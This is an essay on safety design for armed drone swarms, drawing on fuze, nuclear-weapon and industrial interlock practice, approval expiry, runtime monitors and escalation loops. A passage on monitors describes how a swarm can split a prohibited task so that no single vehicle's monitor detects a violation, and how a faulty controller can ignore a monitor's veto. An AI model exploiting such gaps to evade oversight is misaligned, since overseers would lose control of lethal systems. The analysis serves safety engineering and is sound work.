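A fuze must also sense the launch directly. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) describes a missile whose guidance computer reports to the fuze that it has measured 10 g of acceleration for eight seconds. The quiz's most convincing reason for rejecting this as a valid sign of launch is that the fuze has not sensed the acceleration itself. A drone that receives an approved track number over a network likewise relies on another machine's report.

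Redington is just as strict about software. Engineers calculate a fuze's failure rate with a fault tree, a diagram of which faults, alone or together, would cause an accident. If software controls one of the safeguards, they can assume the software always fails and check whether the remaining safeguards meet the limit on their own. They then don't have to estimate how often a complicated program goes wrong, but the method works only if something simpler can still prevent an explosion.

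*MIL-STD-1316E* also requires an electrically fired fuze to drain its firing energy within 30 minutes of failing or of reaching the end of its armed life. So the fuze has a safe state after launch as well as before. None of these features checks the target, so a fuze on a missile flying towards the farmer's van would still arm as designed.

### Nuclear weapons: always and never

A nuclear weapon must work when the President orders its use and must not detonate under any other circumstances. Insiders call these two requirements the "always/never rule", according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the official US handbook.

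With early bombs, the second demand was easy to meet, because crews kept the nuclear material separate until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers began sealing it inside the weapon, which made the weapon ready sooner but meant that preventing an accident depended on switches. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, an engineer's history of these safeguards, Weaver explains that many of the switches ran on a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, and a loose wire could supply the same voltage.

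On 24 January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. One bomb's parachute opened. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a low-voltage switch still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives. Some safety devices of the period armed a bomb when they sensed a fall, and could not distinguish an accidental drop from a deliberate one.

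In the late 1960s Sandia, the laboratory where Weaver works, formed a safety department that tested what fires and crashes did to the components. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers concluded that they couldn't predict what a damaged circuit would do, so they designed around a few parts whose behaviour they could predict:

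1. A barrier surrounds the parts needed for detonation and keeps out stray electricity.
2. Two switches called *strong links* control the way through it. The first opens only for a complex pattern of pulses that a person must enter, and the weapon does not store that pattern. The second opens for another pattern, which the weapon usually generates when it senses the expected flight path. A wrong pattern locks the switch.
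3. A *weak link* is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, made to fail in a fire before the barrier and strong links do. Ideally it sits beside a strong link, so that both get equally hot.

The weak link does the job of Robinson's counterweight, since the damage itself puts the weapon in its safe state.

Strong links protect against accidents, so their patterns need only be unlike anything that lightning or a short circuit would produce. To prevent unauthorised use, many American weapons also have a *permissive action link*, a lock that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. At least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, and each must be able to spot a mistake or forbidden act in the task.

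In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its arming signals. The chance may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. Before then, according to Weaver, it was often unclear whether a stated probability applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Engineers cannot stage enough accidents to test the one-in-a-million limit directly, so they combine safeguards, each of which they can show fails less than once in a thousand times.

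No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but that was also true before the newer safeguards existed, so it is weak evidence that they work. Weaver notes that the clean record encouraged overconfidence in the older designs. The tests of burned and broken components are better evidence, but they depend on fire melting metal in the same way every time, and other people's software behaves much less predictably.

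### Interlocks in factories

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, applies similar thinking to electronic safeguards in industry. The commission's basic guide (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. If a worker lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, an interlock must cut the motor's power and brake the blade to a stop within one second.

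The designer must also state how reliably this has to happen, using one of four *safety integrity levels*. Knowt's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a set of study notes, lists the usual bands for safeguards that act only when needed. At level 1, a safeguard fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so at level 4 it fails between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. The blade cover needs level 2, which means at most one failure in 100 demands.

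The rating covers everything needed to stop the blade, from the switch to the brake. If a person has to do something critical, IEC counts that action too. So if an operator's approval check is the only safeguard and she lets through one wrong target in ten, the check barely reaches level 1, however good the electronics are.

Another industrial rule requires a whole system with several safety functions to meet the strictest requirement among them, unless the functions are sufficiently independent. The fusion program in the truck example draws a map for people and also sends weapons data identifying the object an approval covers. Under this rule, its builders could not hold the whole program only to the requirements for a map display just because it began as one.

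### Two safeguards are rarely a million to one

Suppose two interlocks must both permit an attack, and each wrongly permits it once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Weaver describes the same calculation for nuclear weapons and warns that it is valid only if the safeguards fail for separate reasons.

Engineers usually allow for common-cause failures with a number called the *beta factor*, written β. It is the share of a component's failures whose cause also defeats the other one. If each interlock fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is approximately:

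((1 − β)*p*)² + β*p*

The first term is the chance of two separate failures, and the second is the chance of a shared one. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives a longer formula with the same structure, which also accounts for how long a fault lasts before someone finds and repairs it. Because only the first term is squared, the second soon dominates. With *p* at 1 in 1,000:

| Failures with a shared cause | Both interlocks fail |
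|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 12% | about 1 in 8,300 |
| 20% | about 1 in 5,000 |

A shared cause behind only 5 per cent of failures makes the two interlocks about 50 times more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent. Adding a third interlock would barely help if the shared cause defeats all three. Making each of the two interlocks ten times more reliable would make joint failure about ten times less likely, provided the shared causes also became rarer. Removing the shared cause would make it about 50 times less likely.

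The higher values in the table come from real equipment. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They suggested beta factors of 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the type of equipment, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in the industry's data handbook. The figure rose from 5 to 12 per cent for emergency shutdown valves and from 5 to 20 per cent for fire dampers.

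These figures varied a lot between installations, some of which had no shared failures for certain equipment, and rates measured on oil valves can't be applied to drones. But even in an old industry where they could inspect every part, the engineers had underestimated how often safeguards fail together. Designers without such records often rely on a checklist. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat explain in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* that the IEC method adds up scores from 37 questions about eight kinds of protection. A team could answer all 37 carefully and still not know that the neighbouring brigade's jammer affects both of its safeguards.

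### Small risks in large groups

A failure rate that seems acceptable for one weapon may be too high for a large group. Suppose each of 200 drones has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking without permission during a mission. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ = 0.0198

The chance of at least one unauthorised attack by the group is about 2 per cent per mission, and about even over 35 such missions. To reduce the group's risk to 1 in 10,000 per mission, each drone would need a rate of about 1 in 2 million.

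If all the drones run the same software, they may not fail independently. In the extreme case, any fault that makes one drone attack makes all 200 attack. The chance of an unauthorised attack is then only 1 in 10,000 per mission, but when it happens there are 200 attacks. The average is still 0.02 attacks per mission, the same as when the drones fail independently. A requirement that gives only a rate per drone therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases, although most commanders would probably fear the shared failure much more. Anyone who quotes a failure rate for a swarm has to state what it counts, as Walske did for nuclear weapons, and how many drones might fail together.

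### What changes when systems interact

All these designs work best when the engineers know the safe state beforehand, but interaction with other systems can make a well-chosen state unsafe. The drones shot down by a friendly gun after their operator cancelled her attack were in their safe state, circling at 500 metres. That was safe when they were alone, but with the gun nearby it was safe only if the gun's crew knew to expect them.

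The safeguards also have to be independent. Fuze designers achieve this by relying on different physical signals, such as spin and acceleration, because a fault that imitates one is unlikely to imitate the other. Safeguards in a network often share a map, a satellite signal, a track number or a piece of code, so adding another program that reads the same data does little to help. Redington warns that failures will come from interactions "never conceived of". He traces a space shuttle mission's early return in 1997 to a technician who had not followed an instruction to cut some strings with scissors. A fuel cell failed, the crew shut down less important equipment, moisture built up in the cabin, and one of three essential navigation units stopped working.

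A failure rate is also valid only for the conditions the designers assumed. IEC's guide ties every safety requirement to "a particular environment". The nuclear handbook lists dropping a weapon's container from two inches as a normal condition, and crashes, lightning, fires and bullets as abnormal ones. According to Weaver, an early American study put the chance of an accidental explosion at one in 10 million over the lifetime of a weapon in storage, but with the weapons loaded on aircraft, it put the chance of a hydrogen bomb going off at one in five per decade. For drones, the list of conditions would have to include every friendly jammer, decoy and software version they might meet, and it would go out of date with the next update.

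An enemy is harder to guard against than any of these problems. According to IEC's guide, the standard does not cover precautions against unauthorised people who damage or interfere with a safeguard. If an interlock fails in one of every 1,000 situations that arise by chance, an enemy who finds that situation can create it every time, and the failure rate then approaches 100 per cent. Two interlocks with different weaknesses still help because the enemy must defeat both, but their failure rates no longer show how likely that is.

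Fail-safe behaviour can also become a weakness. A strong link that locks after one wrong signal is a good design inside a sealed warhead, where few people could send it a signal. A drone, however, has to accept radio messages. If it shut down after one badly formed message, an enemy could disarm a whole group by transmitting nonsense.

### Do safeguards lose battles?

Soldiers can reasonably object that anything that can block a wrong attack can also block a justified one. When Sandia's engineers wanted to add sensing switches to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army replied that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. Weaver reports that such improvements routinely took years or even decades to be approved and funded. By 1990, more than twenty years after Sandia proposed its new design, only half of the American stockpile had it. In a manual, the Department of Defense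 describes the compromise as "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", a phrase that doesn't specify how much reliability to give up.

The Army's objection is mathematically sound. Suppose each interlock wrongly permits an attack once in 1,000 demands and wrongly blocks one once in 100, and that the interlocks fail independently:

| Arrangement | Wrong attack goes ahead | Justified attack does not happen |
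|---|---|---|
| One interlock | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two, and both must permit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Two, and either can permit | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three, and any two must permit | about 1 in 330,000 | about 1 in 3,400 |

If wrong and justified attacks came up equally often, a second interlock that must also permit the attack would be worth adding only if a wrong attack was at least ten times as bad as a missed one. That is plainly true of a nuclear detonation, and probably true of killing a family in a van when the alternative is losing track of one launcher for an hour. It is probably false for a ship with a missile ten seconds away. If ten missiles attacked that ship, the two interlocks would stop it from firing at one or more of them 18 per cent of the time.

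Three interlocks with a majority vote make both kinds of error rarer than a single interlock does. Part of the apparent trade-off between safety and reliability therefore depends on how much money, weight and space is available for extra interlocks. Shared causes of failure limit this gain too, because three sensors that lose the same satellite signal will all vote the same way.

The nuclear and fuze designs also lose less reliability to safety measures because they are strictest when nobody wants the weapon to work. Walske's limits apply before the arming signals arrive. A fuze prevents an explosion during storage and transport, then removes its safeguards within moments of a real launch. A designer can therefore demand near-certain safety in the *never* period without losing much reliability in the *always* period. It is uncertain how much the nuclear safeguards reduce reliability, since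 no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since they were introduced.

A ship's gun has no such clear boundary, because it may have to fire just as a friendly ship launches decoys. The crew could still block the gun from firing toward that ship. If the blocked sector were 10 degrees wide and missiles came equally from all directions, the gun would be unable to fire at one missile in 36. That may be acceptable to avoid hitting a friendly ship, but an enemy who knew about the blocked sector would send every missile through it.

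## How can an approval bind many machines at once?

The drones in the truck example received only a track number and a position, so they couldn't check the operator's other limits. One remedy is to include those limits in the message and build each drone so that it can't attack unless every limit is met.

| Part of the approval | Example | What the drone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The operator on duty | The message came from her console, and she has authority over this attack |
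| Object | The vehicle in the attached picture | The vehicle matches, and no program has merged or renumbered its track |
| Place | Within 100 metres of the barn | The target's latest position |
| Time | Until 14:02:30 | Its own clock |
| Number of attacks | One | No drone has used the approval yet |
| Cancellation | The operator withdraws it, or someone comes within 50 metres | Incoming messages and its camera |

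In the earlier timeline, a drone hit the farmer's van at 14:03:40, when the van was 400 metres away. Either the time limit or the place limit would have prevented that. If the drone had attacked at 14:02:20, just after the tracks merged and with the van still beside the truck, only the check for merged tracks would have reliably stopped it. The fusion program would therefore have to report every merge to the drones, which its original specification did not require.

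*ARC* (2026) describes a similar scheme for civil robots, in which an authorisation covers one identified robot, one class of task and one site. A robot authorised to work alone in a warehouse may still need a separate, perhaps stricter, authorisation for a care home.

*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test of a military version. Two drones and a ground vehicle guarded a stretch of coast against a small intruding drone. The system could send a drone to intercept only if its sensors agreed on a threat and a supervisor had approved action against that target. Each approval lasted 15 seconds. The system launched no interceptions in 20 trials with conflicting sensor reports, 20 with a camera report that arrived too late and 20 in which the supervisor refused approval.

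These results mainly show that the software did what its programmers intended. Twenty trials without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16 per cent. The supervisor was a script, so the trials did not test human judgment.

### What a signature proves

A drone can confirm who sent an approval by checking the approval's *digital signature*, which relies on a pair of numbers called keys. The operator's console keeps one key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from the contents of the message. Each drone carries the other key, which it can use to check signatures but not to create them. If anyone changes a single digit of the position in the message, the check fails.

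A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved the message and that nobody has altered it since. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, points out that a signature doesn't show that the order is safe or narrow enough to prevent misuse. The signature is equally valid whether the operator approves after two seconds or twenty.

A copy of a signed approval is just as valid as the original, so each approval also needs a serial number that lets a drone detect one it has already used. A signed approval binds only machines built to check it, so it does not limit the neighbouring brigade's air-defence gun or the enemy's weapons.

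### How long should an approval last?

If an approval is valid for 60 seconds and the target moves at 10 metres a second, the target may be 600 metres from where it was at approval when the drone attacks. If it can drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1.1 square kilometres. Shortening the approval to 15 seconds reduces the distance to 150 metres and the area to a sixteenth.

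The 60 seconds should start when the camera takes the picture, not when the operator presses the button. If the picture was already 20 seconds old when she approved, starting the clock at the button would let the truck travel 800 metres. Borghoff and colleagues found a small error like this in their own system. The first processing step kept the time of the original observation, but later steps replaced it with the current time, so a threat based on a camera report about two seconds old was still treated as valid for a full ten seconds.

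An approval that comes too late has no effect, however carefully the operator considered it. In the simulation, the evidence of a threat stayed valid for about 18.5 seconds after the camera first confirmed the threat. The system launched an interception every time when approval came after 0, 5 or 10 seconds, but in none of 20 trials when it came after 20 seconds.

The operator in the earlier queueing model needed 20 seconds on average to review a request. With an 18.5-second limit, about 40 per cent of her decisions would come too late even if no request ever waited. If requests arrived at 2.7 a minute, about 91 per cent would be late. A short limit protects people near the target but pressures the operator to review faster. Borghoff and colleagues recommend basing the limit on both how long a person is likely to need and how often the sensors report.

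### Why a cancellation may not arrive

Suppose the operator sees a child by the barn and withdraws her approval. If each of the three drones has a 10 per cent chance of missing the message, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will miss it is 27 per cent. Sending the message three times would reduce this to about 0.3 per cent, unless a jammer or a hill blocked every copy.

Asking for confirmation helps only to a limited extent, as the *two generals problem* shows. Two generals on separate hills must attack together or not at all, and they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. He won't attack unless he knows that it arrived, so the second sends a confirmation. But the second general doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived, so he needs a confirmation of it, and so on.

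No number of messages solves the problem. If some exchange did, there would be a shortest one that works. Its last message might not arrive. The sender can't tell whether it did, so he attacks either way, and the other general must therefore attack even without it. But then the exchange would work without its last message, which contradicts its being the shortest.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, used *common knowledge* to explain the difficulty. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They proved that acting together requires common knowledge, and that a group can't gain it through messages that might not arrive. The theorem in *Common knowledge revisited* implies that if the generals also refuse to attack without having communicated, they can guarantee that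 neither attacks alone only by never attacking.

So no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that the three drones will either all stop or all continue. But safety often requires less. Suppose a friendly patrol wants to search the barn after the operator cancels the attack. If each drone confirms only after it has permanently dropped the approval, and the patrol waits for all three confirmations, then no drone will attack on that approval while the patrol is inside, and a missing confirmation will only delay the search.

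An approval that expires unless the operator renews it also avoids the problem, because a drone stops if it receives no renewal. It works like Robinson's railway signal, which needed a constant current to show clear. If the approval lasts 60 seconds, no drone will start an attack more than 60 seconds after the last renewal, even if the cancellation never arrives. The patrol could then go by the time since the last renewal, adding a small margin in case the drones' clocks differ.

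Halpern and Moses point out that people can have common knowledge because they belong to the same group. For example, licensed drivers all know what a red light means. An expiry rule that the designers install in every drone before launch works in much the same way, because nobody has to send it during the attack.

Renewal has its own cost, since a poor link can end an approval that the operator still wants. Suppose the console sends a renewal every five seconds and half of them fail to arrive, independently of each other:

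| Approval lasts | Target moving at 10 metres a second can travel | Chance that every renewal in that time fails |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 150 metres | 12.5% |
| 30 seconds | 300 metres | 1.6% |
| 60 seconds | 600 metres | 0.02% |

It also matters who renews the approval. If the console does so automatically, the renewals show only that the link works, and they would continue even if the operator looked away. If she has to watch the target and hold down a switch, they show that she still has a chance to object. But if she reviews each request for 20 seconds and then watches the attack for 60, she can handle only one request every 80 seconds instead of one every 20.

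### One approval, one attack

A limit of one attack is easy to write into a message but hard to enforce across a group. Suppose all three drones hold the same approval and report to each other when one of them uses it. They fly behind different hills and lose contact. Each still detects the truck and has received no report of an attack, so all three dive at it. The group has then attacked three times, even though each drone kept to the limit of one.

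The designers can prevent this by restricting who may use the approval:

| Rule | Attacks if all three drones lose contact with one another | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any drone with a copy may attack | Up to three | No added delay |
| Two of the three must agree on which drone attacks, and each may agree only once | None | A delay while they exchange messages |
| Only one named drone may attack | At most one | No attack if that drone fails |
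| The console releases one drone just before the attack | At most one | No attack without a link to the console |

If each drone has an 80 per cent chance of completing an attack, limiting the approval to one named drone means that one justified attack in five doesn't happen. The operator could pass the approval to another drone, but only after learning that the first hasn't used it. If she waited 60 seconds for the approval to expire, she would know that the first drone wouldn't attack later, but not whether it already had. She would have to look at the truck again and make a new decision, and by then the truck might be 600 metres away.

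Borghoff and colleagues found by accident that one approval could send two drones after the same target. An approval in their system could be used repeatedly until it expired, and each new sighting of the intruder produced another order with a new number. The program that assigned drones ignored orders with repeated numbers, but these numbers were all new, so it gave each order to whichever drone was nearest. The nearest drone changed as the intruder moved, so both drones went after it and collided. The researchers fixed this by making the program ignore repeated orders against the same target, whatever their number. The fix depends on the system recognising the same target each time.

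A second simulation shows how much a limit on attacks can depend on radio range. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026), four defenders, each guided by a language model, protected an area from intruders. In one design, the defenders divided tasks by automatic auction. No two defenders held the same task in any of 2,035 checks on a perfect network, but at least two did in 27 per cent of checks when radio range was limited.

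Even so, intruders got past this team in only 15 per cent of trials, compared with 32 per cent for a team under a central commander and 29 per cent for defenders who chose independently. Changes to the network moved the auction team's figure by at most 5 percentage points. Duplicated effort apparently did the defence little harm, but if the task were an attack that a person had approved once, each duplicate could become an unapproved attack. The simulation also paused while the language models worked, so it does not show how much delay they would cause in practice.

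*Shepherd Grid Strategy* (2025) suggests that requiring machines to agree can make them less effective when messages are lost. In its simulation of drones intercepting other drones, the success rate of older methods that needed continuous coordination fell to 45 to 50 per cent when a moderate share of messages were lost. A method that let drones act without constant agreement stayed above 80 per cent with up to 60 per cent of messages lost. The methods also differed in other ways, so the need for agreement may not account for the whole gap.

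### A simple program that watches a complex one

Something on the drone must enforce all these limits. A *runtime monitor* is a simple, separately checked component that watches a complex one and blocks or replaces its unsafe commands. The best-known design is Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller that nobody can fully trust, a safe controller that performs less well, and a monitor that selects which controller to use.

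The standards organisation ASTM (2021) has turned this approach into F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft. The monitor may watch the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour, or both. If the function isn't working correctly, or is taking the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disconnects it and starts a recovery function. One of the standard's examples is a system that keeps an aircraft from flying into the ground.

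On the drone in the truck example, the complex part would be the software that finds the truck and plans the dive. The monitor would check the approval's signature, expiry time, area and number of attacks. If any check failed, the monitor would disconnect the targeting software from the controls, and a basic autopilot would make the drone climb and circle.

The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. In a simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, a drone approaching a building at 5 metres a second needed about 4 metres to stop. A limit of 1.5 metres would have been too short, so they set it at 10 metres. A diving drone likewise has a last point at which it can still turn away, and the monitor must check the approval before then.

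Where the monitor's veto is enforced also matters. When the simulated control software was supposed to obey the veto but ignored it because of a fault, the drone hit the building in all ten trials. When a separate gate between that software and the autopilot enforced the same veto, the drone stopped in all ten. Ten trials can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 28 per cent for the gate, but the difference is large and the reason is clear, since the gate doesn't rely on the control software to obey the veto.

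Monitors also block some safe actions. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), a Simplex system can let its complex controller operate only in situations where engineers can prove the safe controller will recover. Filters that correct commands continuously allow more flexibility but can switch rapidly back and forth.

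For weapons, a more serious limit is that a simple monitor can compare times and positions but can't tell a rocket launcher from a milk tanker. That takes complex image software, the kind whose errors the monitor is meant to guard against. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that a second copy of that software could share its design faults. Identifying the target therefore still depends mainly on the operator and whatever independent evidence she has.

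### When safe responses conflict

One aircraft may carry several monitors that issue conflicting instructions. A monitor that enforces a boundary may call for a left turn just as another, which detects high ground, calls for a climb to the right. NASA worked on this problem in the research that led to the ASTM standard. Its design coordinated several monitors and included rules for when safety should take priority over the mission, and when human life should take priority over the aircraft.

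Such a ranking works within one aircraft because one team designs it. If the approval expires for all three drones at once and each monitor makes its drone climb to 500 metres, the drones may collide, even though climbing would be the right response for any one drone alone. The designers could give each drone a different height before launch, or let the monitors coordinate as TCAS units do. Preassigned heights don't depend on radio during the flight, but they protect only against aircraft the designers knew about.

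A monitor can also stop one drone without stopping the attack. Suppose the first drone's monitor blocks its dive because someone is standing near the truck. The group's software detects only that the first drone has failed to attack, so it sends the second, whose camera has a worse view. To prevent this, the monitor has to suspend the approval for the whole group, not just block one command. That again requires a message, and if the message doesn't arrive, the second drone may still attack unless the group also uses renewals.

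Work on monitors for whole groups is at an early stage. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) describes Simplex-type designs across several vehicles as unexplored, and proposes treating the swarm's coordination software as another complex function that a monitor must watch.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) simulated a surveillance group whose vehicles divided up a task that their orders prohibited. Each vehicle's monitor detected no violation, because each vehicle did only a permitted part. A monitor that combined all their reports detected the violation. When some reports went missing, an ordinary version of this monitor sometimes wrongly classified the group as following its orders. Another version kept track of missing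 reports and returned "unknown" in those cases.

That third answer would be useful for counting attacks. If a group monitor can't tell whether a drone has used an approval for one attack, it should treat the approval as used. This will sometimes prevent a justified attack, but counting a missing report as "no attack" could allow a second attack under the same approval.

### What should a drone do when the link fails?

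Once a drone loses contact with its operator, whatever it does next must follow from rules that people set beforehand.

| Response | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and continue the planned flight | It can still observe and may regain contact | It may fly somewhere that has become unsafe |
| Return to base | The crew recovers the drone | The target escapes, and friendly air defences may not expect the drone |
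| Loiter | It can attack later if the operator gives a new approval | It uses up its battery, and several drones may crowd into the same airspace |
| Continue against the approved target | The attack can still succeed | The operator can't stop it if the scene changes |

Militaries have reason to want the last response, because otherwise any break in communications ends the attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes weapons that make the final selection within narrow limits their operators have already set from weapons that become autonomous only when they lose contact. Continuing towards one approved truck is closer to the first kind, but searching for another truck would go beyond the approval.

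An expiry time makes it less risky to let the drone continue after its link fails, because it must hold fire once the approval runs out. How reasonable this is depends on the target. A bridge won't move in 60 seconds, though a bus may drive onto it. The truck may move, its crew may surrender, and the farmer may arrive. For a moving target near civilians, holding fire as soon as the link fails is probably the better default, unless the operator has looked at the scene within the last few seconds.

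The choice is harder for a group, because the link may fail for only one drone. The other two can avoid that drone and plan around it only if they know how it will respond. The designers should therefore set the response before launch and tell nearby friendly units about it. A drone that still has contact could relay a cancellation to one that doesn't. If it relays an approval, it should include the original expiry time so that relaying doesn't extend the approval.

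When the link returns, the drone should request a new approval instead of acting on the old one. The legal framework in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also requires a reconnected device to send a record of the decisions it made while out of contact. This record can help investigators after an attack.

### Can a commander decide in advance?

Some systems will act too fast for an operator to follow, or will be out of contact for hours. For these systems, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, a document in which a commander authorises certain actions beforehand and accepts responsibility for them. Devitt takes the idea from medicine, where patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

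The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would simulate the system's behaviour, slowing down fast operations and speeding up slow ones until people could follow each decision. Devitt suggests that the directive cover the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the conditions it may operate in, the missions it may carry out, the legal rules that apply, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records the system must keep.

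This gives the commander time to think, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado didn't have. She can ask a lawyer about a difficult case or change her mind after a simulation goes badly. Devitt argues that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified, someone should have to set out the justification in advance, but she doesn't argue that any particular weapon is acceptable.

One objection is that this moves the judgment to a time when the commander knows less. She may have days to consider what to do about trucks beside barns, but she can't know that a child will walk out of a particular barn. Medical experience supports the objection. Devitt herself reports considerable evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition can change quickly and in ways nobody discussed. She warns militaries to take this seriously,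 but replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for.

That set may have to be small. Twelve conditions that can each be true or false produce 4,096 possible situations. A team that spent one minute on each would need about 68 hours. Adding eight conditions about a neighbouring unit's systems would produce more than a million situations, which would take the team about two years without a break.

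The planners don't have to consider every combination if the directive lists only the situations in which the system may attack and requires it to hold fire in all others. The remaining danger is a situation that matches the list but has a feature the planners left out, such as a launcher crew that is surrendering. Contact with other automated systems makes this more likely, because their behaviour can change after the commander signs.

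*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further, proposing to turn rules of engagement and mission plans into clauses that a machine checks before it acts. For some kinds of engagement, the system could use force only if a separate legal check for each designated officer allowed it. The paper claims that this applies the commander's judgment to each engagement at the speed of the system, but the commander would have made that judgment earlier, about situations of that general kind. The paper leaves the proposal's application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

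Advance directives are easier to defend when they set outer limits on attacks than when they replace approval. A directive could confine the three drones to one valley and rule out attacks near the clinic, while the operator would still have to approve the attack on the truck in a message that expired after 60 seconds. A ship under missile attack may have no time for this separate approval, so its commander would have to rely on the directive alone.

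## Can automatic halts stop machines that set each other off?

Suppose the operator's three drones fly towards the truck and an enemy air-defence gun automatically fires on them. Her side's software has standing permission to defend the group, so it sends two more drones against the gun. The enemy's software detects them and launches drones of its own. This is an *escalation loop*, a cycle in which each system's response provokes a stronger response from another. Every machine in the loop may be following a rule its own commander approved.

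Suppose the two sides take turns responding, with one response every two seconds, each 30 per cent stronger than the last. After 20 seconds, the tenth response is 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, times as strong as the action that started the exchange. An operator who needs 20 seconds to review one request would still be assessing that first action.

Whether a loop grows depends on how strongly both sides respond. If one side responds to each action with *a* times its strength and the other with *b* times, each full exchange multiplies the strength by *a* × *b*. The loop grows if that product is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

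A harmless example occurred on Amazon in April 2011, when two booksellers' programs were pricing the same textbook on fruit flies. Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, worked out the rules from the daily prices. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other set its price at 1.2706 times its rival's. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1.268, so each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27 per cent. In ten days the more expensive copy went from about $2.2 million to $23.7 million.

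### Five seconds in 2010

Stock exchanges have more experience than armies with automated systems that set each other off, and regulators have investigated the worst incidents in detail. Many exchanges use *circuit breakers*, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too far.

On 6 May 2010, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts at 2:32 p.m. New York time. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion and tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report on the day's events by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The seller's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when other people's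 programs traded more. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment the futures exchange's safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any trades. It then held an auction to find a price, as it does every morning. Prices steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 they had nearly recovered.

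CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can test what would have happened without the pause. Still, prices had been falling for 13 minutes and began to rise within seconds of the pause, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The pause covered only the futures. Many shares and funds, which traded on other exchanges, kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. According to the SEC, many were at a penny or less, or as high as $100,000. CME Group afterwards urged regulators to require uniform limits across all connected markets.

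Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash on 6 May with the three days before it and found that the fastest traders adjusted their holdings to price changes in the same way as usual. A test of any of their programs on an ordinary day would therefore probably have found nothing wrong. The fast traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. People who apply this crash to war often describe it as high-speed programs running wild, which is more dramatic than the trading records support. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, for example, calls such programs the primary drivers.

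### More than a thousand separate halts

After 2010, American exchanges gave each share and fund its own circuit breaker, which pauses trading for at least five minutes when the price leaves a moving band. On the morning of 24 August 2015, these breakers halted trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

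A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders compare the two. That morning they often couldn't, because five minutes after trading began, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. A trader who doesn't know what the basket is worth will offer a low price for the fund, which can push it out of its band and trigger another halt. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because a fund holding only Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, and all of those shares had opened on time.

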